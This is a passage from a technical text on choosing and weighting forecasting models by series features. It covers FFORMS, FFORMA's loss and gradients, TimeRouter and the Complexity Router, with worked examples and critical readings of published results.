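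In the example from the last section, the three-year forecasts from year 7 were 32, 32, 32 for the naive method, 34, 36, 38 for drift and 29, 29, 29 for the moving average. The squared differences add up to 56 for naive and drift, 27 for naive and the moving average, and 155 for drift and the moving average. Dividing by their total, 238, gives features of 0.24, 0.11 and 0.65. These show that drift's forecasts differ most from the others. Calculating them doesn't require estimating trend or seasonality from seven observations.

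Dividing by the total makes series of different sizes comparable, but it also removes information about how much the forecasts disagree overall. Three forecasts within 1% of each other can have the same features as three that differ by 50%. A forecaster could restore this information by adding the total as a feature, divided by the average absolute change in the history, as in MASE.

For each of the 28 pairs of their eight candidate models, Kang and colleagues measured the disagreement between the upper ends of the two prediction intervals and between the lower ends, which gave 56 features. They trained the same kind of meta-learner on these features, on the 42 series features, and on both together. They tested on M4 and on monthly sales of 955 product and location combinations from a North American food manufacturer, where the first fits had at most 27 months of history.

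| Inputs to the meta-learner | M4, mean MASE | Food manufacturer, mean MASE |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1.9040 | 0.9555 |
| 42 series features | 1.5586 | 0.9599 |
| 56 disagreement features | 1.5478 | 0.9365 |
| Both | 1.5507 | 0.9367 |

On M4, the two kinds of feature performed about equally well, with no significant difference in average rank, but the version using both ranked significantly better than either alone. On the food manufacturer's short series, the 42 features did slightly worse than equal weights, while the disagreement features did 2% better. This would be expected if short histories make series features unreliable, but the result comes from one company and one test year.

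The large improvement over equal weights on M4 is less impressive than it looks. Daily series are 4% of the collection but account for nearly a third of the improvement. On these series, *Peeking inside FFORMS* (Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, 2019) reports a MASE of 24.46 for the seasonal naive method and 3.27 for repeating the last value. An equal-weight average that includes the seasonal naive method is bound to be poor. Disagreement features achieved 3.23, hardly better than repeating the last value. Much of what the meta-learner learned from daily series was probably to ignore the seasonal naive method.

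Disagreement features require forecasts from every model in the pool for each series. Combining the models requires those forecasts anyway, but selecting a single model loses most of its saving in computing time.

### Recent errors as features

The most direct evidence about a candidate model is how well it has recently forecast the same series. A forecaster can go back one more horizon, score every candidate's forecasts for that period, and use the scores as features. In the ten-year example, the features would come from forecasts of years 5 to 7 made in year 4, and the target would still come from years 8 to 10.

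| Candidate model | MASE, years 5 to 7 (feature) | MASE, years 8 to 10 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Drift | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Moving average | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The naive method is best both times, but the other two methods swap ranks. Computing the feature also uses up part of the series' history, so drift had only four observations in the first column.

Barak describes a 2016 experiment in which Kück, Crone and Freitag gave a neural network such errors as inputs, using the 111 monthly series of the NN3 forecasting competition. Including the errors made the forecasts more accurate, so they add useful information to series features. Whether series features add useful information to errors depends mostly on how noisy the errors are, and a simple model shows how.

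Suppose a forecaster wants to know the true average gap in MASE between two candidates on one series. Series features give a prediction of that gap, and the true gaps scatter around the prediction with standard deviation τ. Each backtest gives the true gap plus noise with standard deviation σ, and there are k independent backtests. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with this weight on the backtests:

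w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ k)

Suppose τ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. The backtest results should then get a weight of 0.10 with one backtest, 0.50 with nine, and 0.80 with 36, and the prediction from the features should get the rest. A yearly series with a dozen observations has room for one backtest at most, so the features should dominate. Walmart's longest daily series, with 1,941 days, have room for dozens of separate 28-day tests, so the features should matter much less there, unless the older tests are out of date.

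By the same formula, series features are worth computing only if they reduce τ by predicting the gap better than its average over the reference set, which a forecaster can use without any features. The formula also implies that a meta-learner with backtest errors among its inputs should be given the length of the series or the number of backtests, because a backtest error is more reliable when it averages many tests.

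Barak has some evidence that choosing a model from series features alone can work as well as fitting every candidate. On NN3, with four exponential smoothing models as candidates, Barak gave the meta-learners the results of 17 statistical tests for trend, seasonality and unit roots. The best meta-learner had a test error (sMAPE relative to always using the model with trend and seasonality) of 0.945. Fitting all four models and choosing by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the history and penalises extra parameters, gave 0.979. Choosing the best model for every series would have given 0.903. The Akaike criterion measures one-step fit within the history and is a weaker benchmark than a proper backtest. The test set also seems to have had only about 30 series, since nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth.

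### Which features matter

In the same experiment, Barak replaced the 17 tests with 21 general features from earlier work by Hyndman and colleagues. Average accuracy in identifying the best model fell from 53% to 43%, a difference of about three series out of 30, and average sMAPE rose from 13.87% to 14.12%. The tests have an advantage here because most of them check for a trend or a seasonal pattern, and the four candidate models differ only in whether they include these.

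A larger experiment in Barak's thesis uses the M3 collection and holds out a fifth of it for testing. It compares features from *tsfresh* and *tsfeatures*, three learners, and two pools of forecasting methods. The simple pool has five exponential smoothing models and Theta. The complex pool has six methods that include their own selection or averaging step, such as automatic ARIMA and THieF, which forecasts the series at several time scales and reconciles the results. XGBoost, one of the learners, builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The table shows the geometric mean, across series, of the error relative to that of a forecast that repeats the last value.

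| Meta-learner | Simple pool, *tsfresh* | Simple pool, *tsfeatures* | Complex pool, *tsfresh* | Complex pool, *tsfeatures* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.962 | 1.028 | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| Random forest | 0.868 | 0.928 | 0.824 | 0.857 |
| XGBoost | 0.885 | 0.939 | 0.843 | 0.890 |

The larger feature library gives lower error in every comparison. With a random forest, it reduces the error by 6% on the simple pool and 4% on the complex one. Replacing a single decision tree with a forest reduces the error by a similar amount. Whether meta-learning beats the best single method depends on the pool. On the simple pool, Theta alone scored 0.865, slightly better than the best meta-learner. On the complex pool, the best single method, THieF, scored 0.872, and the random forest beat it with either feature set.

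Barak then divided the features into ten groups and measured how much the random forest relied on each. Unit-root statistics ranked first on both pools, followed by the coefficients of autoregressive models and autocorrelations. Quantiles ranked ninth and descriptive statistics such as the mean and variance ranked last, as the argument about units would suggest. Features from the trend and seasonal decomposition ranked only eighth on the simple pool and sixth on the complex one. The ranks are based on the average importance of the features in each group, so a large group with a few strong features can rank low. Features that carry the same information also split the measured importance between them.

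Removing a group and retraining is a better test of whether it is needed. Barak removed groups one at a time, least important first:

| Groups left | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pool | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| Complex pool | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.853 |

On the complex pool the error falls until six groups are left and then rises. Barak concludes that removing the weakest features improves accuracy. The simple pool casts doubt on how precise this result is, since the error there jumps to 0.915 with six groups and falls back to 0.880 with four. That swing is larger than the 0.020 improvement on the complex pool, where the lowest error, 0.805, is also the best of ten attempts. The table does support the conclusions that a forest can lose several groups with little loss of accuracy and that one or two groups are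 too few. Barak also tested 10,000 monthly M4 series using only four features (an autocorrelation, a unit-root statistic, an autoregressive coefficient and the coefficient of variation). A random forest still beat all five of its candidate models, both when it selected one and when it averaged them.

How much feature selection helps depends on the learner. On the cash machine data, Barak and colleagues cut their 24 features to 12 by testing how well each one on its own predicted the best model. With six candidate models, their neural network's sMAPE fell from 21.7% to 21.0%, while their random forest's stayed at 20.9%. Before the cut, the network's error was identical to that of one candidate, TBATS, so it had apparently picked TBATS for every test series. Trees already ignore features that do not improve their splits, so they have less to gain from feature selection.

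Barak and colleagues also replaced the features with their first three principal components, and almost every learner performed worse. Those three captured 99.96% of the variance, which is very high for 21 varying features, probably because the features were not scaled and those with the largest values dominated the components. Even with scaled features, the directions in which series vary most need not be the ones that distinguish series with different best models. The result may not carry over to other collections, since the test set had only 22 series and Widodo and Budi found in 2013 that principal components improved their forecasts.

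Talagala and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered to FFORMS, a random forest that selects a single model, for each sampling frequency in M4. One of their measures shuffles a feature's values among the series and records how much accuracy drops. On yearly data, trend strength and the Phillips–Perron statistic mattered most. On hourly data, the strength of the daily cycle ranked first, spectral entropy second, and the strength of the weekly cycle in the middle. Series length ranked last, but M4's hourly series all have between 700 and 960 observations, so length could do little to distinguish them.

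Partial dependence plots show how the forest's average probability of choosing each model changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. In the monthly plots, which cover five exponential smoothing models, each model's probability stays between roughly 3% and 5% across the whole range of linearity or series length. No single feature changes the probabilities much by itself, so the forest must rely on combinations of features. On hourly data, for example, the effect of linearity depends on the autocorrelation that remains at the seasonal lag after seasonal differencing.

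Importance measures show which features a meta-learner uses, which is useful only to the extent that it chooses models well. FFORMS had a lower MASE than any individual candidate model on weekly and hourly data. On yearly, quarterly, monthly and daily data, at least one candidate did better when used for all series. On yearly data, that candidate was the drift method, with a MASE of 3.07 against 3.17 for FFORMS, even though trend strength was the forest's most important feature.

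## Predicting which model will do best

Each row of the training table pairs the features of a series with the errors of every candidate model. A forecaster who wants one model per series can train a meta-learner on this table in three ways. A classifier learns which model had the smallest error. A ranking method learns the order of the models from best to worst. An error predictor learns how large each model's error is, and the forecaster then uses the model with the smallest predicted error.

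### Why naming the winner is the wrong goal

Suppose four products have identical features, including strong growth. Drift extends the average growth of the whole history. Trend smoothing extends recent growth, and damped-trend smoothing does the same but shrinks the growth a little more at every step. Their MASEs are:

| Product | Drift | Trend smoothing | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.92 | 0.95 |
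| 2 | **0.80** | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.30 | **1.00** | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.61 | **1.22** |
| Average MASE | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Products 1 and 2 kept growing, product 3 slowed down, and product 4 stopped growing. Because the four products have identical features, any meta-learner has to pick the same model for all of them. The classifier picks drift, which won twice. The ranking method picks trend smoothing, which has the best average rank. The error predictor picks damped-trend smoothing, which won only once but has the lowest average error. An oracle that knew the outcomes and picked the winner for each product would have an average error of 0.98, and the error predictor comes within 0.03 of that.

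The classifier goes wrong because drift's lead of 0.02 on product 1 counts for as much as its deficit of 0.70 on product 4. For a series with features x, the two approaches choose

classifier: the model j with the highest P(j has the lowest error | x)

error predictor: the model j with the lowest E(error of j | x)

The second line minimises average error. Regret is the difference between the chosen model's error and the best model's error. Accuracy at picking the best model measures how often regret is zero, but ignores its size otherwise. In Barak's comparison of two feature sets, this accuracy fell by ten percentage points while sMAPE rose by less than 2%.

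A forecaster can also fix the classifier by changing how training penalizes mistakes. With two candidate models, it is enough to weight each training row by the absolute difference between the models' errors. The total weight of the misclassified rows then equals the total regret. With more models, each row needs a separate penalty for each wrong choice.

Much of the variation in errors is between series rather than between models. In the table, for example, all three models did worse on product 4 than on product 1. Much of what a regression on raw errors learns is therefore which series are hard, which doesn't help in choosing a model. Predicting each model's error relative to the pool average avoids this. Picking the smallest prediction also favours models whose errors the regression has underestimated. If ten models all have a true MASE of 1.0 and the prediction errors have a standard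 deviation of 0.1, the smallest prediction will be about 0.85. This is harmless when the models are equally good, but with a large pool it can lead to choosing a poor one.

### Rules written by experts

The first systems for choosing models by feature used hand-written rules instead of learning from a training table. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, recorded five forecasting experts explaining their reasoning as they forecast six series. From the recordings and the published literature, they wrote 99 rules based on 18 features. The rules set the weights for combining four simple methods rather than picking one. The methods are repeating the last value, a straight-line regression, and two versions of exponential smoothing with a trend.

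An analyst had to judge many of the features from a plot or from knowledge of the subject. When Collopy and Armstrong forecast General Motors' sales from data up to 1970, they saw a sharp drop in the last year and marked it as unusual. They later learned that a strike had cost the company a fifth of its annual sales. Their rule for unusual last observations had a large effect on the forecast. None of the 42 features in the M4 entry could distinguish a strike from a lasting decline when the drop first appeared. However, two analysts could code the same series differently. When Collopy and Armstrong coded 36 series independently, they agreed on 89% of the features on average, but only 75% of the time on whether a trend was in units or percentages.

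They calibrated the rules on 36 yearly series from the M1 competition and tested them on 90 others in three batches, recalibrating between batches. The median percentage error was 13% lower than that of an equally weighted combination of five smoothing methods one year ahead, and 42% lower six years ahead. The six-year difference was so large partly because the benchmark was weak. At least one of the five methods always forecasts a flat line, and 87% of the series had an upward trend. At six years, the combination was no better than its typical member.

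The gains also depended on the series. The rules did slightly worse than equal weights when the history had two or more signs of instability, such as a sudden jump in level. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, put the improvement at a third under ideal conditions, including a strong trend and a long horizon, and at zero otherwise.

*Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) used a much simpler method, damped-trend smoothing, for every series and came close to the rules' accuracy. On the same 90 series, its median error one year ahead was 2.8%, against 3.0% for the 99 rules. Six years ahead, the rules were more accurate, with a median error of 11.9% against 14.8%, but they took far more work.

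Gardner's comparison with a later system is stronger evidence against selection, because that system would have done better by always choosing damped-trend smoothing, one of its available methods. In 1996 Vokurka and colleagues had automated the rules with software that measured the features and chose the method. Over 126 series and all six horizons, the system's median error was 10.5%. Damped-trend smoothing alone had a median error of 8.4%, even when Gardner fitted it by squared error, as Vokurka and colleagues did, and left the data unadjusted.

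### The first learned selectors

Shah (1997), in *Model selection in univariate time series forecasting using discriminant analysis*, replaced the experts with a statistical classifier. Discriminant analysis groups the training series by winning model and computes the average features μₖ of each group. A new series with features x gets a score for each model k:

score of k = xᵀS⁻¹μₖ − ½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

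Here S is the covariance matrix of the features within groups and πₖ is the share of series on which model k did best. The rule chooses the model with the highest score. With a single feature and equal shares, that is the model whose group has the average nearest to the new series' value. For example, if trend strength averages 0.9 in the series where drift did best and 0.5 in those where smoothing did best, the rule chooses drift above 0.7 and smoothing below it. On the 203 quarterly series of M1, Shah's rule gave more accurate forecasts than using any single model for every series.

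The formula separates the groups with straight boundaries, but decision trees can also use boundaries that are not straight. In 2004 Prudêncio and Ludermir trained a tree to choose between exponential smoothing and a small neural network for series without a trend. In a second study, they ranked three models on M3 series by training a classifier for each pair to predict which model would do better. In 2010 Christiane Lemke and Bogdan Gabrys gave their meta-learners features of the pool of methods as well as features of the series, and found that combining the top-ranked methods beat picking a single one.

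### FFORMS

FFORMS, short for feature-based forecast model selection, is the best-known classifier of this kind. Talagala and colleagues train and use it in four steps.

1. Build a training table by temporal holdout, with simulated series added to the real ones.
2. Replace the errors in each row with the name of the model that had the lowest error. This name is the class label.
3. Train a random forest to predict the label from the features.
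4. For a new series, compute the features from its full history and pass them through every tree. Each tree votes for one model, and the model with the most votes makes the forecast.

Each tree in the forest repeatedly splits the reference series by their features, using the splits that best separate series with different best models. Suppose ten series reach one point in a tree, and drift was the best model for six of them and damped-trend smoothing for four. The usual measure of how mixed they are, the Gini impurity, is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. If splitting on whether trend strength exceeds 0.8 puts five of the drift series on one side and the other five series on the other, the impurities are 0 and 0.32, which average 0.16. The tree will use that split unless another feature gives a lower average. Every tree trains on a different random sample of the series, so the trees make different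 mistakes and the vote cancels some of them.

Similar candidates can split the vote. In the version for M4, Talagala and colleagues list 19 candidates, six of which are forms of exponential smoothing. If 500 trees give 45 votes to each of the six and 60 to drift, and no other model gets more than 60, FFORMS uses drift even though 270 trees voted for some form of smoothing. This splitting, combined with labels that ignore near-ties, can lead FFORMS to pick an odd model over a safe one. Adding up the votes of similar models before choosing would help.

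FFORMS was first tested in two experiments. In one, the forest's reference set for training consisted of the M1 series and series simulated from them, and the test set was M3. In the other, the reference set came from M3 and the test set was M1. The forest was therefore not trained on the test series, unlike the M4 entry that learned from earlier periods of the series it had to forecast. Talagala and colleagues report that its accuracy was comparable to that of several benchmarks and common automatic methods. This is a modest result, since the forest mostly matched automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing rather than beating them.

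The table gives mean MASE on M4. The best single candidate for each frequency is the one that did best in the test itself, so a forecaster would have needed some luck to choose it beforehand.

| Frequency | FFORMS | Best single candidate | Average of the candidates | Second-place M4 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.17 | 3.07 | 4.09 | 3.06 |
| Quarterly | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Monthly | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
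| Weekly | 2.31 | 2.49 | 6.96 | 2.11 |
| Daily | 3.57 | 3.25 | 7.94 | 3.34 |
| Hourly | 0.84 | 1.09 | 3.93 | 0.81 |

FFORMS beats the average of the candidate models everywhere, but that average is a weak benchmark. It seems to include a white noise model, which a forecaster would normally leave out of a simple average because it forecasts the historical mean and had a weekly MASE of 49.91.

Weighting each frequency by its number of series gives an overall MASE of about 1.65 for FFORMS and 1.70 for Theta, the best candidate that a forecaster could have used for all 100,000 series. Using the best candidate for each of the six frequencies would have given 1.58, but those candidates are chosen with hindsight. Hindsight is less of an advantage here than it is for a single series, because a forecaster could probably have found a good yearly model by testing on earlier data from the 23,000 yearly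 series. The second-place entry, which learned weights for its nine models instead of choosing one, scored 1.55 and beat FFORMS at every frequency.

### Predicting the errors

FFORMPP keeps the features and the holdout but drops the labels. It models the errors of all the candidates together as a function of the features, by a method called Bayesian multivariate surface regression:

errors of the m models = linear part + curves in single features + surfaces in several features + noise

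The curves and surfaces bend at points called knots, and the method estimates where the knots should lie instead of fixing them beforehand. A surface can show, for example, that the drift model's error falls as trend strength rises, but only when the series is not very noisy. For a new series, the regression predicts the error of every candidate model. The forecaster can use the model with the lowest predicted error or combine the four models with the lowest predicted errors.

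Modelling the errors jointly matters because they rise and fall together. Suppose the regression predicts a MASE of 1.0 for one model and 1.2 for another, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two errors were independent, the first model would have a 61% chance of doing better. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.22, and the chance rises to 81%. A classifier's vote does not distinguish these two situations from a third, in which the models perform about equally well.

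On M4, the evidence that error prediction beats classification is mixed. FFORMPP's four-model combination beat FFORMS on monthly data, with a MASE of 0.89 against 0.98, but did slightly worse on daily data and clearly worse on hourly data. The comparison is confounded because FFORMPP combines four models while FFORMS picks one, and because FFORMPP had no real daily or hourly series to train on. An experiment that changed only the prediction target would be a better test.

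### TimeRouter: a classifier that can abstain

Pretrained forecasters have revived the selection problem because none is best on every kind of series. *TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) selects among four of them: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial. For each model, it trains a separate set of boosted decision trees to predict whether that model will have the lowest MASE on a given series. TimeRouter uses 305 inputs, including statistics of the series, compressed copies of the series and of the four forecasts, and each model's error on the last stretch of the known history.

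For a new series, TimeRouter scales the four scores to add up to one and computes two numbers. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. The diversity is the standard deviation of the four forecasts at each step, divided by the scale of the series and averaged over the horizon. TimeRouter uses the top-scoring model only if the margin is at least 0.12 and the diversity is at least 0.02. Otherwise it averages all four forecasts, with weights inversely proportional to their recent errors.

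Suppose the four answers are 0.60, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05. Scaled to sum to 1, they become 0.48, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.04. The margin is 0.20, so the first model is used alone if the forecasts differ enough. With answers of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is only 0.04, so the forecasts are averaged. If the models' recent MASEs are 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, their weights in the average are 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11.

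On GIFT-Eval, TimeRouter scored 0.6765, against 0.6978 for Chronos-2, the best single model. The score is the geometric mean, over 97 tasks, of a method's MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive method, so TimeRouter's relative error was about 3% lower. A competing system that uses a large language model to choose the combination scored 0.6768. The two systems are effectively tied on accuracy, since the 0.0003 gap is no larger than the gap between versions of TimeRouter that use different implementations of boosted trees. TimeRouter is much faster, taking about 10 milliseconds to route each series, compared with an estimated half a second for the other system.

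Ning and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. Most kinds of classifier did about equally well, with random forests scoring 0.6776 and a small neural network 0.6787. Logistic regression, the only linear one, scored 0.6836. Removing the option to average, so that TimeRouter always used its top model, worsened the overall score by 0.0013. It worsened the score by 0.0090 on long horizons but improved it by 0.0014 on short ones. They attribute the long-horizon gain from averaging to disagreement between the forecasts being more informative there. But they removed the margin and diversity tests together, and the diversity test can hardly matter much, because when four forecasts nearly coincide, their average is nearly the same as any one of them. Most of the gain probably comes from the margin test.

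The choice of pool mattered more:

| Pool | Score |
|---|---|
| All four models | 0.6765 |
| Without FlowState | 0.6807 |
| Without PatchTST-FM | 0.6814 |
| Without Sundial | 0.6834 |
| Without Chronos-2 | 0.6876 |
| Chronos-2 and Sundial only | 0.6847 |

Sundial has the worst individual score of the four models, 0.7502, but removing it hurts the pool more than removing FlowState or PatchTST-FM. It is also the best partner for Chronos-2. Its errors presumably differ most from the other models' errors, which helps a pool more than a good average score does.

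An equal-weight average of the four models can benefit from such differences too, but Ning and colleagues don't report its score. Nor do they report the score from using their weighted average for every series. The version that always picks a single model for each series scored about 0.6778, so the classifiers do better than always using Chronos-2. Whether they beat averaging remains open. Averaging is the natural alternative because TimeRouter already needs all four forecasts. Its inputs include every model's forecast and every model's error on a recent window, so all four models have to forecast each series twice before the routing begins. The 10 milliseconds do not include the time this takes.

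Two choices in the training data also limit the result. Ning and colleagues dropped every row on which the best of the four models had a MASE above 1, so the classifiers were not trained on the hardest series. The roughly 155,000 remaining rows come from about 93 tasks of the same benchmark. These rows do not overlap with the test data, and Ning and colleagues chose the two thresholds with folds that keep each task together, but the test still doesn't show how TimeRouter would do on a retailer's own sales.

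### The Complexity Router: when accuracy has a price

A selector that runs every model saves no computing time. In *The Complexity Router*, Soni, Guduguntla and Das (2026) choose for each series, before running any model, between a pretrained forecaster and DLinear, a faster linear network trained on all the series in a dataset. On their hardware, DLinear forecast 7,870 series a second on an ordinary processor, while the pretrained model Chronos forecast 0.6 a second on a graphics processor. At those speeds, Walmart's 30,490 product-store series would take DLinear four seconds and Chronos 14 hours. Soni and colleagues caution that processing series in batches might narrow the gap.

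The router sends a series to the pretrained model if it passes the threshold for at least one of four features: spectral entropy, the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), the correlation between values one season apart, and the strength of a linear trend. To set the thresholds, Soni and colleagues ran both models on 40% of the series. They sorted these series by each feature, split them into tenths, and placed the threshold at the first tenth in which the pretrained model won more than 60% of the time. They also tried a logistic regression on the same features.

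Soni and colleagues tested the rule on the daily series of M4, where the two models are almost equally accurate. The results below are for the 2,537 series they had not used to set the thresholds. The MASEs are lower than other M4 daily figures because they scale errors by the change over a week instead of a day.

| Method | Share sent to the pretrained model | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Always DLinear | 0% | 1.233 |
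| Random choice | 31.6% | 1.225 |
| Always pretrained | 100% | 1.206 |
| One-threshold rule | 31.6% | 1.179 |
| Logistic regression | 51.6% | 1.172 |
| Oracle, same share as the rule | 31.6% | 1.072 |

The rule is more accurate than using either model throughout, and it calls the expensive pretrained model for fewer than a third of the series. However, it has little skill at predicting which model will do better. The pretrained model was better on 61% of the series that the rule sent to it and on 45% of the rest, so the rule picked the better model for about 57% of series. Its gain of 0.046 over random choice is 30% of the oracle's gain at the same share of series sent to the pretrained model.

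Most of that gain comes from the seasonal correlation, which alone gives 1.183 with 19.1% of the series sent to the pretrained model. The trend threshold never applies on M4, because the pretrained model did not win often enough in any group of weakly trending series. Logistic regression does no better than the rule when it sends the same share of series to the pretrained model. It does better on a mixed collection of M4 and 862 road traffic sensors, with a MASE of 1.059 against 1.081. But the pretrained model wins on nearly all the traffic series, and Soni and colleagues did not tell the router which dataset a series came from. In practice a forecaster would know, and could send every traffic series to the pretrained model without using any features.

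Whether the router saves money depends on how much more the pretrained model costs. With costs in units of one DLinear call, α as the share of series sent to the pretrained model, C as the cost of one of its calls and ε as the cost of computing the features, the expected cost per series is

αC + (1 − α) + ε

Computing the features takes about as long as seven DLinear calls, so ε = 7. Let C be the time a pretrained call takes, measured in DLinear calls, and α the share of forecasts the router sends to the pretrained model. The router then takes less time than always using the pretrained model if C exceeds 1 + ε ÷ (1 − α), which is 1 + 7 ÷ 0.69, or about 11. At C = 10 the router takes 7% more time than the pretrained model alone. At C = 100 it takes 39% as much time, and at C = 1,000 it takes 32%.

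Soni and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the series, and the rule beat the pretrained model in all of them. But all 100 reuse the same forecasts, from a single run of each model at a single forecast origin, so they don't show whether the result would hold with new runs or other origins. On the traffic data, retraining DLinear changed its MASE by about 0.05, more than the 0.027 gap between the two models on M4. Retraining could therefore change which series the router should send to each model. The pretrained models also received only the last 30 days of each M4 series. They may do better with more history, which would give the router less reason to send series elsewhere.

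Both versions of the router learn from win-or-lose labels, so they share the flaw of the classifier in the four-product example. The size of the gain matters even more when the more accurate model costs extra. A forecaster who pays for each call should send a series to the pretrained model only if the expected reduction in error is worth the price. Deciding this requires a prediction of the difference between the two models' errors, which a 61% chance of winning doesn't provide.

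## Predicting weights for a combination

A meta-learner can also keep every candidate model and, for each series, set the weights for averaging their forecasts. The best-known method of this kind, FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), came second in the M4 competition. Later weighting methods borrow much of its design, including a training loss that, if fully minimized, puts all the weight on a single model for each series.

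### How FFORMA turns features into weights

Montero-Manso built the pool from nine methods that software can fit automatically. Naive, seasonal naive and drift need almost no fitting. ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta are standard methods. TBATS adds wave-shaped seasonal cycles and autocorrelated errors to exponential smoothing. Another method removes the seasonal pattern and fits an autoregression to what is left. The ninth is a small neural network that forecasts a series from its own recent values.

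For each series, FFORMA computes the 42 features and uses them to give every candidate model a score, s₁ to s₉. A score can be any number. The softmax function turns the nine scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉))

The weights are positive and add up to one. They depend only on differences between the scores, and a model that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight. The final forecast is the weighted average of the nine models' forecasts, with the same weights over the whole horizon. FFORMA replaces any negative result with zero, because M4 contains no negative observations.

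The scores come from boosted decision trees, trained with XGBoost. All nine models start with the same score, and so with a weight of one ninth each. Each round of training adds one tree per model. The tree for ARIMA, for example, splits the series by their features into groups, called leaves, and raises or lowers ARIMA's score by a different amount in each leaf. The M4 entry used 94 rounds, or 846 trees.

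### The loss and its derivatives

XGBoost lets users supply their own loss, the quantity that training reduces. FFORMA's loss for one series is

L = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₉e₉

where eᵢ is the error of model i in the training table, a variant of OWA. Training adds this up over all series. If a forecaster drew one model at random, with the weights as probabilities, L would be the expected error.

XGBoost needs to know how L responds to each score. Raising sᵢ raises wᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other weight wⱼ at a rate of wᵢwⱼ. The first derivative, or gradient, is therefore

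gᵢ = wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)eᵢ − (sum over the other models of wᵢwⱼeⱼ) = wᵢ(eᵢ − L)

The gradient of the loss with respect to a model's score is the model's weight times the difference between its error and the weighted mean error. A model with a lower error than the weighted mean has a negative gradient, so raising its score lowers the loss.

Differentiating again gives the second derivative, hᵢ = gᵢ(1 − 2wᵢ). XGBoost uses both to decide how far to move the score of model i in a leaf:

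change in score = − step size × (sum of gᵢ) ÷ (sum of hᵢ + 1)

The sums run over the series in the leaf, and the 1 is XGBoost's default protection against large changes based on few series. This formula works only if the second derivatives are positive. When a model is better than the mean and has less than half the weight, gᵢ and hᵢ are both negative. Without the added 1, and with a single series in the leaf, the model's score would then change by −1 ÷ (1 − 2wᵢ) times the step size, which is a decrease even though the model is good. With equal weights, every score would decrease by the same amount, so the weights would not change.

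The package avoids this by using a larger number:

hᵢ′ = eᵢwᵢ(1 − wᵢ) − gᵢwᵢ

This equals the true second derivative plus wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)L, so it is an upper bound. It is also never negative, since it is at least eᵢwᵢ(1 − wᵢ)². The larger denominator makes the steps smaller, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction.

### One update by hand

Suppose the pool has only three models, with errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 and equal weights. The loss is 3.3 ÷ 3 = 1.1. The table shows one update with the M4 entry's step size of 0.58, in a leaf with so many similar series that the added 1 makes no difference.

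| | ARIMA | Theta | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | −0.100 | −0.033 | 0.133 |
| True second derivative | −0.033 | −0.011 | 0.044 |
| Upper bound | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.289 |
| Change in score | 0.275 | 0.083 | −0.268 |
| Weight after | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

For example, ARIMA's score changes by 0.58 × 0.100 ÷ 0.211 = 0.275. The loss falls from 1.10 to 1.04. If the leaf held only five such series, the added 1 would roughly halve the changes in score.

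Theta gains a little weight in this update because its error is just below the mean. Its weight falls in the second update because ARIMA's score rises faster. Theta's own score starts to fall in the third, because enough weight has moved to ARIMA to bring the mean below 1.0. After ten updates the weights are 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01.

### Why the loss leads to selection

FFORMA's loss is a weighted sum of fixed errors, so it is linear in the weights. Because the weights add up to one, the loss is lowest when the model with the smallest error has all the weight. The same holds for the average errors over a large group of series with the same features. With unlimited data and training, FFORMA would therefore give all the weight to the model with the lowest expected error, which is the same model that a method predicting errors would choose.

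In the earlier example of four growing products with identical features, FFORMA's weights would converge to 100% for damped-trend smoothing, although it was the best model for only one product. This is a problem for Montero-Manso's claim that the weights can serve as probabilities that each model is the best. To be those probabilities, they would have to converge to 50% for drift, 25% for trend smoothing and 25% for damped-trend smoothing.

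Any blending comes from training that stops before it reaches this point. Suppose two models have average errors of 1.00 and 1.01 in a large leaf that stays the same from round to round. Their scores move apart by about 0.0115 a round, so after 94 rounds the weights are roughly 75% and 25%. If the errors are 1.0 and 1.1, the better model has practically all the weight after the same number of rounds. The amount of blending therefore depends on the number of rounds and the step size. A training function in the successor package defaults to 200 rounds with a step size of 0.03, which would give weights of about 76% and 24% for errors of 1.0 and 1.1.

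Stopping early has the sensible effect of keeping weights mixed when models are nearly tied, but not when one is clearly better. However, the amount of mixing depends on the step size and the number of rounds, neither of which measures how much the combination would gain from mixing.

The loss cannot measure that gain because it contains only errors, not forecasts. For MASE, the loss is still an upper bound on the error of the combined forecast, so lowering the loss also lowers the largest error the combination can have. For sMAPE, the combined error can exceed the loss, as the earlier example with forecasts of 1 and 9 for an actual value of 1 showed. Half of OWA, FFORMA's own error measure, is sMAPE, so the same can happen with OWA, but only when the forecasts are very far apart.

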